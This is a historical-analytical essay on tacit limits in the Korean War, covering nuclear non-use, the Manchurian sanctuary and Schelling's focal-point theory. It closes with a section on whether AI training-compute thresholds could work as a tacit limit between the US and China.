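The bomb became a public issue on 30 November, five days into the main Chinese offensive. Truman (1950), in *The President's News Conference*, said that the United States would take whatever steps the military situation required. A reporter asked whether that included the atomic bomb. "That includes every weapon that we have," Truman replied, and added that there had always been "active consideration of its use". He also said he did not want to see it used, because it was a terrible weapon that killed people who had nothing to do with the aggression.

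Reporters then asked whether the targets would be military or civilian. Truman said that the military would have to decide, and that the commander in the field, who was MacArthur, would have charge of the weapons. Later the same day the White House said that only the president could authorise the use of the bomb, and that he had not done so. The press release described considering the bomb as routine, since any country that has a weapon will consider using it. But the law it cited set the bomb apart from other weapons, since MacArthur did not need the president's permission to fire artillery or drop napalm.

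The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, arrived in Washington on 4 December and met Truman six times in five days, according to the joint statement published by the Truman Library (1950). The Quebec Agreement of 1943 had given Britain a veto, since each country needed the other's consent before using the bomb against anyone else, but a new arrangement cancelled the agreement in 1948, according to a staff study by the US State Department (1952). Attlee wanted Truman to promise at least to consult Britain.

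Truman privately told Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, Truman said that writing down a man's word did not make it any better, according to a note by Jessup, an American ambassador who advised Acheson. On the last day of the talks, however, Acheson told Attlee that the joint statement should not commit the United States to advance consultation. The University of Toronto Libraries' *Truman-Attlee Discussions* describes the argument that followed over whether the Americans had agreed to "consult" their allies or only to "inform" them. Britain was still unsure in 1951, when its foreign secretary, Herbert Morrison, raised the matter again with Acheson (Jessup, in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*).

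### Bombs on Guam and practice flights over Korea

Truman made his most serious preparations the following spring. On 6 April 1951, five days before he dismissed MacArthur, he agreed to transfer the nuclear components for nine bombs from the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that held them, to the Air Force. The Joint Chiefs had received reports of a Soviet air build-up in the Far East and wanted to be able to retaliate if bombers attacked the UN army from outside Korea. Aircraft that could carry the bombs moved to Guam, about 2,000 miles from Korea. The attack did not come, and Truman never ordered the aircraft beyond Guam.

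In the autumn of 1951, American forces rehearsed atomic strikes in Operation Hudson Harbor. Single B-29s flew from Okinawa to North Korea and dropped dummy or conventional bombs, while staff officers practised choosing targets and arranging the strikes. They found they could seldom locate a large body of enemy troops in time to bomb it.

### Eisenhower's council, spring 1953

Eisenhower took office in January 1953 with far fewer reservations about the bomb. He came back to the subject so often in National Security Council meetings that it was clearly more than a passing thought, though he may have been thinking aloud or testing his generals. The minutes are summaries that an official wrote a few days after each meeting, and the published versions leave out some passages.

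The first discussion was about Kaesong, a zone of about 28 square miles that both sides had spared for the sake of the armistice talks. General Clark reported that it was full of communist troops and supplies. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), Eisenhower said on 11 February that the United States should consider using tactical (battlefield) atomic weapons there because the zone was a good target. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, did not want to mention this to the allies yet. John Foster Dulles, the new secretary of state, complained that the Soviet Union had managed to set atomic weapons apart from other weapons, and he wanted to "break down this false distinction".

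On 31 March Eisenhower admitted to civilian advisers that Korea offered few good tactical targets. He still thought atomic weapons would be worth using if they produced a substantial victory and moved the front to the waist of the peninsula. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records that he and Dulles agreed completely that the "tabu" on the weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. Dulles conceded that world opinion ruled out an atomic attack for the time being.

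By 6 May 1953, Eisenhower was convinced that his administration had to consider the bomb "simply another weapon in our arsenal". He asked whether four North Korean airfields might be a suitable place to test its effects, and Bradley doubted that they were (US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 143d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953)). A week later the president suggested that using atomic bombs against Chinese dugouts might be cheaper than shipping ordinary shells across the Pacific to fire at them.

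The Joint Chiefs advised that any serious attempt to win would mean extending the war beyond Korea and, as Eisenhower summed up their view, using the atomic bomb. On 20 May, the council adopted their plan as a "general guide" in case conditions required "more positive action", but it did not decide to attack (US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 145th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953)). When Eisenhower asked what they would have to do to be ready by May 1954, Bradley said they would need to start enlarging the South Korean army and stockpiling ammunition at once.

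### Why "no nuclear weapons" is a line

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argued that a limit on the size or targets of atomic weapons would have been much harder to establish in Korea than a limit of no atomic weapons. He developed the point in an appendix replying to people who called the atomic bomb just another weapon. They argued that the distinction between a small atomic bomb and a large ordinary one is imaginary because the two do similar damage.

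Schelling answered that most limits in war would fail the same test. The land on one side of the Yalu is much like the land on the other, and an economist could show that sending aircraft to a war is little different from sending soldiers. Enemies still treat crossing a border or bringing in a new nationality as a threshold, because each expects the other to react. The limit depends on this shared expectation, which can form around a distinction with little physical basis. Schelling wrote that nobody proposes to ban bows and arrows for killing people, because there is a tradition of using them, whereas the tradition for atomic weapons was not to use them.

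Even in the 1950s, engineers could build atomic weapons in almost any size, and armies could deliver them in many ways against many kinds of target. A rule allowing only small ones would therefore have been a matter of degree, and the two sides would have had no reason to choose the same maximum size. A rule against using any nuclear weapons was as clear as a rule against using any gas.

Schelling proposed to test this with another matching puzzle, in which each participant writes down a limit on nuclear weapons. The limit can specify the weapons' size, their targets, how often each side may use them, whether a side must give a warning, or anything else. He predicted that people who wrote down a simple, all-or-nothing rule would match others, while those with more elaborate proposals would match few or none. His prediction is plausible given his other puzzles, but he reported no results.

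His argument works better against limits on size than against limits on place. "Atomic weapons in Korea only" would have been a recognisable rule, because both sides already respected the border. Dulles came close to proposing it on 3 December 1953, when the National Security Council discussed what to do if China broke the armistice. Admiral Arthur Radford, Bradley's successor, was ready to strike China from the air "from Shanghai all the way north". Dulles preferred a full atomic strike inside Korea and the bombing of troop concentrations in and near it, because this was less likely to bring in the Soviet Union. But the US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 173d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) shows how hard such a rule might have been to keep. Eisenhower wanted to hit Peking and insisted that Manchuria would never again be a sanctuary for enemy aircraft,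 then conceded that airfields near the Yalu were different from targets in southern China.

Schelling thought that the first use of nuclear weapons would probably destroy the limit on their use in later wars as well. A government that used them would be fighting for its original aims while also bargaining over their future role, and the bargaining could matter more. He compared this to a boy pulling a knife on his teacher. From then on, the teacher cares less about the original quarrel than about how he responds to the knife.

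Governments can also weaken or strengthen the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons in peacetime. A country that wanted to be free to use atomic weapons could blast canals and harbours with them until people got used to nuclear explosions, while one that wanted to preserve the distinction could agree to suspend tests. Eisenhower and Dulles tried to weaken the distinction with words. In the autumn of 1953 a policy document declared nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". The State and Defense departments soon disagreed about what this sentence meant, as Smith (1953) told Eisenhower in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*.

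Schelling returned to these efforts in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), where he pointed out that "conventional" can mean ordinary and can also describe something that people observe as if by agreement. Nuclear weapons are unconventional in the second sense, whatever their size. An American delegation told NATO in 1954 that the weapons must now count as conventional. Schelling argued that declaring this could not make it true. A government can tear up a treaty, but it cannot cancel a tacit convention alone, because the convention exists in other people's minds.

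Schelling also thought the convention grew stronger with time. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" in which no nation had used the bomb against another, and Schelling took him to mean that those years were an investment too valuable to waste. When China entered the Korean War, only five years had passed since Nagasaki. Schelling did not recall fear of setting a precedent being an important consideration for the American government or public at the time. His memory of the war was imperfect, since he placed Attlee's visit during the defence of Pusan, which had ended more than two months earlier. But he was unlikely to forget a consideration that would have supported his theory.

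### Few targets, and a growing stockpile

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The American figures below are official counts that the Pentagon has since declassified. The Soviet figures are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who study nuclear arsenals.

| Year | American nuclear weapons | Soviet nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
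| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |

A shortage of bombs can help explain why the United States did not use them in the first winter of the war. It had to keep most of them for a possible war with the Soviet Union, and Canadian officials warned on 3 December 1950 that using any in Korea would waste the "ultimate strategic weapon in an area of secondary importance" (University of Toronto Libraries' *Korea and the Atomic Bomb*). But by 1953 the American stockpile had nearly quadrupled, and Eisenhower was describing atomic weapons as a way to save money.

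The lack of targets lasted longer. American analysts later looked for occasions when an atomic bomb would have been useful. One was the night of 25 November 1950, when three Chinese divisions seemed to be camped around the village of Taechon. A single bomb exploding in the air could have destroyed them as a fighting force if they were where intelligence placed them, but the analysts rated that intelligence as poor (Nautilus Institute's *The 66th CCF Army at Taechon, Korea, as an Atomic Target* (2012)). An army on the move also offers a target for only a few hours.

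By 1953 everyone knew where the Chinese were, but they had dug in along a 150-mile front. At a meeting in March, General J. Lawton Collins, the Army chief of staff, said he was "very skeptical" about using atomic weapons against them. Tests the week before had shown that men who were well dug in could survive very close to an explosion. General Vandenberg of the Air Force hoped any bombs would be used on the bases in Manchuria instead, where he thought they would be effective (US State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion*).

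The generals repeated this distinction to the National Security Council on 13 May. They saw no good strategic targets inside Korea, but they were "most anxious" to have atomic weapons for any operation outside it, and said that none of those operations would work without them (US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 144th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953)). The lack of good targets therefore explains why the US didn't use atomic bombs on the front line, but not why it didn't use them on Manchuria.

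The nuclear limit thus depended partly on the limit at the Yalu, because American bombers had little use for atomic weapons while the United States respected that border. The border limit seems to have depended on the nuclear limit in turn, since American generals saw little point in crossing the Yalu without using atomic weapons. Schelling suspected that some sanctuaries might be by-products of the ban on nuclear weapons and might disappear with it.

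### Allies and the Soviet air force

Eisenhower's advisers expected serious trouble with the allies if the United States widened the war. Walter Bedell Smith, the under secretary of state, told the council on 13 May that allied governments might withdraw their troops from Korea and that NATO would probably "fall to pieces temporarily". He thought a quick victory would win most of them back. Eisenhower was less sure. He said many Europeans would rather surrender to communism than live through a global war, because it would obliterate European civilisation. He added that the United States desperately needed those allies for its own defence.

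America's allies could object to the use of nuclear weapons but could not veto it. In February 1953 Eisenhower suggested asking any ally that opposed atomic weapons to supply three or more divisions to drive the communists back instead, but he then ruled against discussing the weapons with allies. When he told the British and French about his plans at Bermuda in December, Dulles described their resistance as "very stubborn". Winston Churchill, who was prime minister again, predicted worldwide revulsion if the United States used the weapons first, and feared Soviet attacks on British cities. Yet before they parted he told Eisenhower that he minded an announcement of the plans more than the plans themselves (US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 174th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953)). He may have said this to keep on good terms with the president, but it suggests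 that public reaction worried him at least as much as the weapons did.

The minutes show fear of the Soviet Union just as clearly. On 20 May Eisenhower called Soviet intervention his "only real worry" about the plan. He was thinking of air raids on Japanese cities, which were almost defenceless. General Collins added that Pusan and Inchon were also very attractive targets. In March he had warned that one atomic bomb in Pusan harbour could seriously damage the American position. The Chinese army was spread along a long front while American supplies arrived through a few ports, so a nuclear exchange confined to Korea might have hurt the United States more, even though it was the stronger nuclear power.

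This fear was mainly about a wider war. Eisenhower would have had reason to worry about Soviet bombers even if he had attacked Manchuria with ordinary bombs, so the fear helps explain why Manchuria was a sanctuary more than why nuclear weapons were not used. A Soviet atomic reply became a more realistic danger as the Soviet stockpile grew.

### Taboo or precedent?

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a moral taboo on nuclear weapons was emerging during the Korean War and helped to restrain American leaders. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), T. V. Paul describes a tradition rather than a taboo and puts more weight on reputation. He argues that leaders hold back because they do not want to look like aggressors or set a precedent that others might follow.

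The best evidence for a moral objection is Truman's revulsion at killing women and children, which sounded sincere and which he expressed while his army was in full retreat. But his objection to killing civilians did not rule out an attack on troops or airfields, and four months later he sent atomic bombs to Guam.

Eisenhower and Dulles are better evidence of the taboo's effect because they disliked it and wanted to destroy it. Personal moral feeling therefore cannot explain much of their restraint, and they would have had no reason to destroy the taboo if it had not constrained them. Dulles thought the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons was false, but he admitted that it prevented the United States from using the bomb. This suggests that the taboo restrained them through the political opposition they would face from allies and the public. "Taboo" and "allied opposition"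 are therefore partly the same explanation, since the allies objected both to the bomb itself and to the danger of Soviet retaliation.

At the March 1953 meeting, Paul Nitze raised a concern about reputation that Paul's theory does not emphasise. He worried that if atomic weapons failed against Chinese trenches, the failure would "depreciate the value of our stockpile", because the bomb would look weak and the Soviet Union would then be harder to deter. In the minutes of the six meetings between February and May, nobody argues for preserving a tradition of non-use for its own sake. That fits Schelling's recollection, although a few passages are omitted from the minutes and could change this conclusion.

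The records give most support to three explanations: the lack of good targets in Korea, the danger of Soviet intervention and the likely reaction of allies. Each still applied in 1953, when the stockpile was much larger and President Eisenhower had few moral doubts about using the bomb. But his restraint is weaker evidence than it looks, because he was in office for only the last six months of the war and had a reasonable prospect of an armistice during most of the last four.

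More recent experiments suggest that public aversion to nuclear weapons depends heavily on their usefulness. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on an al-Qaeda laboratory that was building a nuclear bomb. When both strikes had a 90% chance of destroying it, about 19% preferred the nuclear one. The share rose to about 39% when the conventional strike's chance was 70%, and to just over half when it was 45%. Most opponents of a nuclear strike seemed to fear that it would set a precedent for attacks on the United States or its allies.

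Sagan and Valentino found even less resistance to using nuclear weapons in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). They described a war in which the United States could either lose 20,000 soldiers in an invasion or drop an atomic bomb on an Iranian city, killing 100,000 civilians. Nearly 60% of the Americans surveyed said they would approve of the bombing, and the share hardly changed when civilian deaths rose to two million.

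The respondents were answering questions about hypothetical wars, sixty years or more after Korea. Their answers still count against the idea that ordinary Americans find nuclear use unthinkable. The results fit the discussions of 1953 quite well, because Eisenhower's advisers also spent much of their time debating whether the bomb would be effective. The main difference is the fear of setting a precedent, which may have become common only after decades without nuclear use.

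### Did nuclear threats end the war?

Dulles later credited the armistice to an American threat. In May 1953 he had warned Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, that the United States might widen the war if the talks failed, and he expected the message to reach Beijing. Nehru denied passing on any such threat. Slantchev says Eisenhower gave a nuclear warning on 14 December 1952, after visiting Korea, but in public that day Eisenhower promised only "deeds" and did not mention the bomb.

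In *Atomic Diplomacy During the Korean War* (1988), the historian Roger Dingman argued that the American signals were much less clear than Dulles claimed. Rosemary Foot, in *Nuclear Coercion and the Ending of the Korean Conflict*, published in the same journal issue, also doubted that the signals had been decisive and pointed to other reasons for China to compromise.

The council's minutes support the sceptics. On 6 May the Joint Chiefs advised against even faking a build-up, because they did not think it would fool the communists. On 20 May Eisenhower was anxious to keep the plan among the people in the room and officials working on a separate policy study, and a secret plan could not frighten the enemy. The Americans did drop hints. Smith had just told British and Commonwealth ambassadors that the United States would not accept an endless stalemate if the talks collapsed, but a hint like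 this was not a definite reference to nuclear weapons.

The order of events is a bigger problem for Dulles's account. Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and documents from the Soviet archives show that his successors decided on 19 March to seek an end to the war. On 30 March Zhou Enlai offered to let a neutral country take charge of prisoners who did not want to go home, which had been the main obstacle to an armistice. Dulles told the council the next day that an armistice on the terms Truman had sought might now be possible. He did not warn Nehru until seven weeks later. The warning might have hastened the final agreement on prisoners, which the two sides signed on 8 June, but the communists had made their most important concession before he gave it.

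A more general fear of Eisenhower could have influenced China earlier. He had won the election on a promise to deal with Korea, and in early 1953 he threatened to "unleash" the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan. Historians who have worked with Chinese sources, such as Shu Guang Zhang, report that Mao expected him to escalate. But that winter Mao prepared mainly for American landings on the North Korean coast, so he seems to have feared a conventional attack most.

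## Were the limits in Korea the product of tacit bargaining?

Tacit bargaining explains the air limits in Korea better than it explains where the front settled, and the evidence on nuclear weapons is mixed. A limit that held supports Schelling's theory only if each side could have gone further and held back partly because it expected the other to do the same. The sides must also have chosen that line because it stood out from others that would have served them equally well.

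The expectation is the hardest part to prove. One check is to ask what a side would have done if its enemy had broken the limit. If the United States would have refrained from bombing Manchuria even after Soviet bombers attacked Pusan, it was restraining itself for its own reasons, not as part of a bargain.

Ten years after the armistice, Halperin (1963), in *The limiting process in the Korean war*, asked how the limits came about. He had already written a book on arms control with Schelling. Neither man could read the enemy's files. Stueck (1998), in *The Korean War As History*, recounts that historians got American records first, then British, Canadian and Australian ones, and finally Chinese and Soviet ones.

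### Evidence of a bargain

The clearest statement that the limits were mutual comes from secret testimony at the 1951 Senate hearings, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Redacted Testimony Fully Explains Why General MacArthur Was Fired*. General Vandenberg told the senators that China had not used its aircraft against front-line troops, Korean ports or bases in Japan. American ships could shell the coast, launch aircraft and land troops without interference from the Chinese air force. "The sanctuary business, as it is called, is operating on both sides," he said. General Bradley agreed that the United States was fighting under "rather favorable rules".

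Both generals were defending Truman's policy against MacArthur, so they had reason to emphasise its benefits. They could also have known that the limits were mutual but kept to them for other reasons. American contingency plans are better evidence. Truman sent atomic bombs to Guam in case bombers attacked the UN army from outside Korea, so American restraint was at least partly conditional on the enemy's.

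It is much harder to show that Beijing or Moscow spared Pusan and Japan in return for the sanctuary in Manchuria. Most of China's fighters could not reach Pusan, and Stalin was avoiding an open war with the United States from the start, before he could know how much the Americans would hold back.

### Reasons that did not require a bargain

American leaders had other reasons to limit the war. Gibby's *National Policy and Military Strategy* describes allies who "desperately" wanted to avoid a wider war and greatly constrained American strategy. Allied opposition, rather than a wish to repay Chinese restraint, stopped the plan for hot pursuit, which is a problem for Schelling's theory.

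Aircraft were also scarce. Vandenberg testified that the air groups in Korea were about a quarter of what the United States could muster, and that four times as many would be "a drop in the bucket" over China. Bellamy (2012) argues in *Sanctuary in the Korean War* that the United States could have struck Manchuria but held back to protect its aims in Europe and to avoid war with the Soviet Union.

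These reasons depended on what the enemy might do. The allies opposed a wider war because they expected China and the Soviet Union to fight it, and Europe needed protection because the Soviet army might attack there. In a passage that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling wrote that the Soviet Union held "a tidal wave of military manpower" in reserve. But fear of an enemy's reaction is only deterrence, and a bargain also requires each side to hold back because the other does.

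Scarcity and the priority of Europe better explain how much force the United States used than where it stopped. A shortage of aircraft is a good reason not to bomb the whole of China, but it does little to explain why a crew already over the Yalu was forbidden to attack the guns on the far bank.

Ordinary respect for borders might explain that, but Schelling replied in *The Strategy of Conflict* that such distinctions are "legalistic" rather than legal. China was not legally obliged to retaliate for a deliberate crossing of the Yalu and could simply have resisted the intruders. He thought the border mattered because there was usually no other plausible place to stop. However, China's defence treaty with the Soviet Union gave this border a practical importance that a mere landmark would not have had. Nobody can say how much of the restraint came from the treaty and how much from the line being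 obvious.

Some of the restraint on the communist side may have come from weakness, which the encyclopedia article *Limited War* distinguishes from limits that governments set deliberately. China had no nuclear weapons to use, but the Soviet Union could have done much more than it did, at least from the air.

Conflicting American statements weaken the remaining possibility, that the Americans simply told China what the limits were. Truman said publicly that he had no intention of carrying the war into China, but other prominent Americans were calling for exactly that. According to North's *A New Perspective on the Korean War*, the political scientist Allen Whiting thought these calls had an important effect that later denials did little to undo. Washington and Beijing had no direct relations through which to clear up the confusion, so China had to judge American intentions largely by where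 American aircraft went, which is how tacit bargaining is supposed to work.

### The three limits compared

| | Ground: a front near the 38th parallel | Air: no attacks across the Yalu | Nuclear: no use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Could the sides have gone further?** | Perhaps: Van Fleet thought his army could keep advancing in June 1951, but China's last offensives had failed. | The United States could and the Soviet Union could reach Japan, but most Chinese fighters lacked the range to hit Pusan. | The United States could, while the Soviet Union had only about five weapons in 1950 and China had none. |
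| **Did each hold back because it expected the other to?** | There is little sign of it: both had learned how costly another advance would be. | Vandenberg saw the sanctuary as mutual, but no comparable statement explains Chinese or Soviet restraint. | Only in part: Eisenhower worried about Soviet air raids on Japan, whether or not he used atomic bombs. |
| **Did prominence help to select the line?** | Not at the end: the negotiators chose the line of contact over the parallel. | Probably: the border lasted, while the Americans relaxed most of the belts they had drawn beside it. | Probably: Dulles thought the distinction false but admitted that it restrained him. |
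| **Did a side have its own reasons?** | Yes: Truman could say that he had repelled the invasion. | Yes: the allies opposed hot pursuit, and aircraft were scarce. | Yes: the generals saw few good targets in Korea. |
| **Did the sides state the limit openly?** | Yes: they negotiated the final line for more than four months. | In part: Truman disclaimed any intention to attack China but made no binding promise. | No: Truman and Eisenhower both kept the option open. |
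| **What can the evidence not decide?** | Whether two tired armies would have stopped there without a famous line nearby. | Whether China and the Soviet Union spared Pusan and Japan in exchange for Manchuria. | Whether the limit would have survived if the talks had failed in 1953. |

The air limit comes closest to a tacit bargain because the United States had the means to break it, expected a response if it did, and kept the border as the limit even as it changed the rules around it. The final ceasefire line came from explicit negotiation and military strength. The distinction in kind between nuclear and conventional weapons did constrain American leaders, but the Soviet Union had few bombs to hold back, so this was not much of an exchange.

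### Can the theory fail?

After a war ends, it is easy to find something conspicuous near the place where it stopped. If the front in Korea had settled at the waist of the peninsula, the waist would now be the textbook example of a tacit limit. Schelling's caution about how likely a limit was makes this problem worse, because it let him accept every crossing of the 38th parallel without giving up any of his argument.

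Some outcomes would still have been evidence against Schelling. If American fighters had regularly flown 15 miles into Manchuria, and China had tolerated that distance but no more, a stable limit would have formed at a place with nothing to distinguish it. Nothing like this happened in Korea. The nearest case was the American 12-mile rule near Soviet territory, but that was a private order with exceptions. The absence of such a limit supports Schelling, though the evidence comes from a single war.

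Schelling did not think reasoning alone could settle such questions. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, cites a passage in which Schelling calls part of the study of mixed-motive games "necessarily empirical". He meant that even the principles of good strategy in such games depend on how people actually behave.

According to a critique of Schelling in Military Strategy Magazine, nobody can isolate a leader's exact reason for acting, even in a case as well documented as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, because several considerations work together. That is a good reason to distrust claims that prominence caused a limit, but it also applies to claims that the allies or the shortage of aircraft caused it. Historians can still learn something from cases where one reason changed and the others didn't. For example, the growth of the American nuclear stockpile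 rules out a shortage of bombs as the reason for restraint in 1953.

### The failure in Vietnam

In 1965 the United States began Rolling Thunder, a bombing campaign that was intended to make North Vietnam negotiate but did not. Schelling had been advising John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, on the direction of the war. Military Strategy Magazine presumes that Schelling's ideas shaped what McNaughton expected from the bombing, but the extent of Schelling's involvement is unclear. The journalist Fred Kaplan has linked him closely to the campaign, and Schelling's biographer Robert Dodge vigorously disputes Kaplan's account.

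Rolling Thunder is strong evidence against the idea that a government can use bombs to send its enemy a precise message, but weaker evidence against tacit limits. The Americans wanted North Vietnam to change its behaviour, a much bigger demand than asking an enemy to stay on its side of a river. They also increased the pressure gradually. Schelling's own argument about "some gas" suggests why that would be hard to interpret, since no clear line separates a little more bombing from a little less.

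Schelling's later explanation was less convincing. He said the Americans had wanted to show the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, that they could tolerate more pain, but that the Viet Cong "weren't rational". People who will accept almost any losses to win may be rational if they prefer a long war to any compromise on offer. In that case, the two sides have no shared interest that a focal point could help them act on. Schelling's theory gives no way to tell in advance whether an enemy is like that.

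### Could deterrence do the work alone?

*Explaining Limited Conflicts* (Kilgour and Zagare, 2007) presents a mathematical model of a two-player game in which threats and uncertainty produce a limited war.

1. The challenger either leaves things as they are or starts a conflict.
2. The defender gives in, responds at the same level, or escalates.
3. If the defender has responded at the same level, the challenger either stops, which leaves a limited conflict, or escalates.
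4. If the challenger escalates, the defender either gives way or escalates too, which means all-out conflict.

In Kilgour and Zagare's model, each player knows its own preferences but is unsure of the other's. Under the preferences they assume, limited conflict would never occur if both players knew each other's preferences, because either the challenger would do nothing or the defender would give in at once. Limited conflict is most likely when the challenger wrongly expects the defender to give in.

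They see this pattern in the autumn of 1950. The UN command crossed the parallel because it thought China would probably stay out. When China attacked, the Americans had to consider that an enemy willing to fight in Korea might be willing to fight a wider war. Within days Marshall decided to use political, economic and psychological means "to limit the war".

With the model's illustrative payoffs, even a modest chance that the defender will match an escalation is enough to deter a challenger. A limited conflict is worth 40 to the challenger, and an escalation that the defender does not match is worth 45. All-out conflict is worth 25 to a challenger who would rather fight one than give way. If *q* is the chance that the defender matches an escalation, escalating is worth 45(1 − *q*) + 25*q* to this challenger on average, which is less than 40 whenever *q* is above 25%. For a challenger who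 would rather give way, all-out conflict is worth 0, so *q* only has to exceed about 11%.

The payoffs also show why the conflict starts at all. The status quo is worth 60 to the challenger and an immediate concession is worth 100. Let *p* be the chance that the defender fights at the lower level, and suppose it otherwise gives in and the challenger will go no further. Starting a conflict is then worth 100(1 − *p*) + 40*p*, which is more than 60 as long as *p* is below two-thirds. Limited war is thus a middling case, in which the defender looks weak enough to challenge but proves too dangerous to push further. (These thresholds are calculated here from the published payoffs.)

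None of these calculations depends on how conspicuous the line is, but they don't make focal points unnecessary, because Kilgour and Zagare start by assuming a "saliency", a term they take from Schelling. A saliency is a barrier that both sides recognise, so both know whether anyone has crossed it and both treat crossing it as a serious escalation. Kilgour and Zagare explain why a country might stop at the Yalu once both sides see the river as such a barrier, while Schelling tried to explain why they would see the river that way rather than a line fifteen miles beyond it.

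The model is also less definite than it looks. For any given set of beliefs, it allows two to six patterns of rational behaviour, and Kilgour and Zagare do not claim to know which will occur. Their reading of Korea is also questionable, because they call China's warnings unambiguous, while officials in Washington had good reasons to doubt the message that reached them through Panikkar.

### Five conditions for a tacit limit

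The Korean record suggests that a tacit limit is most likely to hold under five conditions.

1. The limit differs in kind from the alternatives.
2. It has no equally prominent rival.
3. Each side can see when the other breaks it.
4. Each side prefers mutual observance to mutual breach.
5. Each side controls its own forces.

Schelling argued for two of the conditions, that a limit should differ in kind and that it should have no rival. The conditions about visibility, preferences and control come from interpreting what happened in Korea, although he mentioned in passing that violations should be easy to recognise and that a government should be able to enforce a limit on its own commanders.

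The dispute over prisoners of war shows how competing focal points can make agreement harder. "Every prisoner goes home" and "no prisoner goes home against his will" are both simple, absolute rules. Each side defended one, and Military Strategy Magazine notes that both treated the issue as non-negotiable. A difference in kind did not help them agree, because there were two such rules to choose from. The 38th parallel and the line of contact competed in a similar way when the negotiators drew the ceasefire line.

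Fear of a response will not prevent a breach that the enemy cannot see. American officials knew about the hidden Soviet pilots, but the public did not. In E-International Relations' interview *Austin Carson*, Carson describes the two governments' silence about the pilots as tacit cooperation. It was therefore enough for the rival government to see the breach, even though the public could not.

But silence also weakened the limit that kept Soviet forces out of the war. Schelling wrote that an enemy deciding how to respond will consider what he has "tacitly acquiesced in" if he does nothing. By saying nothing about the Soviet pilots, Washington in effect accepted a looser rule, under which Soviet forces could take part as long as no one had to acknowledge them.

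Even when both sides would rather both observe a limit than both break it, each may be tempted to break it alone. Suppose each month of the war is worth *M* to a country while both sides observe the limit, *B* while only that country breaks it, and *W* after both have broken it. If the enemy takes *k* months to respond and the war then lasts another *n* months, the country gains *k*(*B* − *M*) by breaking the limit first and later loses *n*(*M* − *W*). The country does better by observing the limit only if the loss is larger than the gain. Secrecy makes a breach more tempting by increasing *k*.

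Field's article describes what can happen when *n* is close to zero. The mathematician John von Neumann thought the United States should attack the Soviet Union immediately, because he saw the nuclear standoff as a game the two sides would play only once. Both would have been better off if neither attacked, but each seemed to do better by attacking, no matter what the other did. The Cold War did not turn out as he expected. In Korea, no single raid on Manchuria was likely to end the war, so both sides had to consider what the following months would be like without the limit.

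The limits could survive without each side having perfect control of its own forces. American pilots strafed a Soviet airfield by mistake and chased MiGs over the Yalu against orders, and the limit survived. Schelling observed that China could tolerate an occasional trespasser without giving up its right to object to trespassing. MacArthur's campaign for a wider war was more dangerous than these violations because he spoke as the commander of the UN forces.

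## Could a ceiling on training compute serve as a tacit limit between AI rivals?

A ceiling on training compute would make a weak tacit limit between the United States and China. It does badly on most of the five conditions drawn from the Korean War. The two governments could easily have different numbers in mind, and neither could be sure the other was staying below the ceiling. A fixed ceiling would also permit more capable models every year. In any case, both governments declined to slow AI development in 2026. The best argument for a ceiling is that large amounts of compute require chips, buildings and electricity that are hard to hide.

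### What regulators count

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Engineers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes FLOP from FLOPS, the number of operations per second, which measures hardware speed.

Training a language model takes roughly 6*ND* floating-point operations (FLOP), where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives its training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

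Regulators use compute because developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can reliably measure in advance how dangerous a model will be. Using compute also keeps the burden of regulation small because, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can train frontier models, and they do it only once or twice a year.

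### Thresholds in law and in a draft treaty

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. In October 2023 President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶, for the United States, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California later used 10²⁶ in a state law, SB 53. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much lower thresholds. Its draft treaty, from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, would have the United States and China lead a coalition against large training runs.

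| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What follows above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The developer must evaluate the model's safety and test it by simulating attacks | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer must publish safety information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to report the run and its security measures to the government | Revoked |
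| MIRI draft treaty | 10²² | The coalition must approve and monitor the run | Proposal |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for fine-tuning an existing model | Nobody may carry out the run | Proposal |

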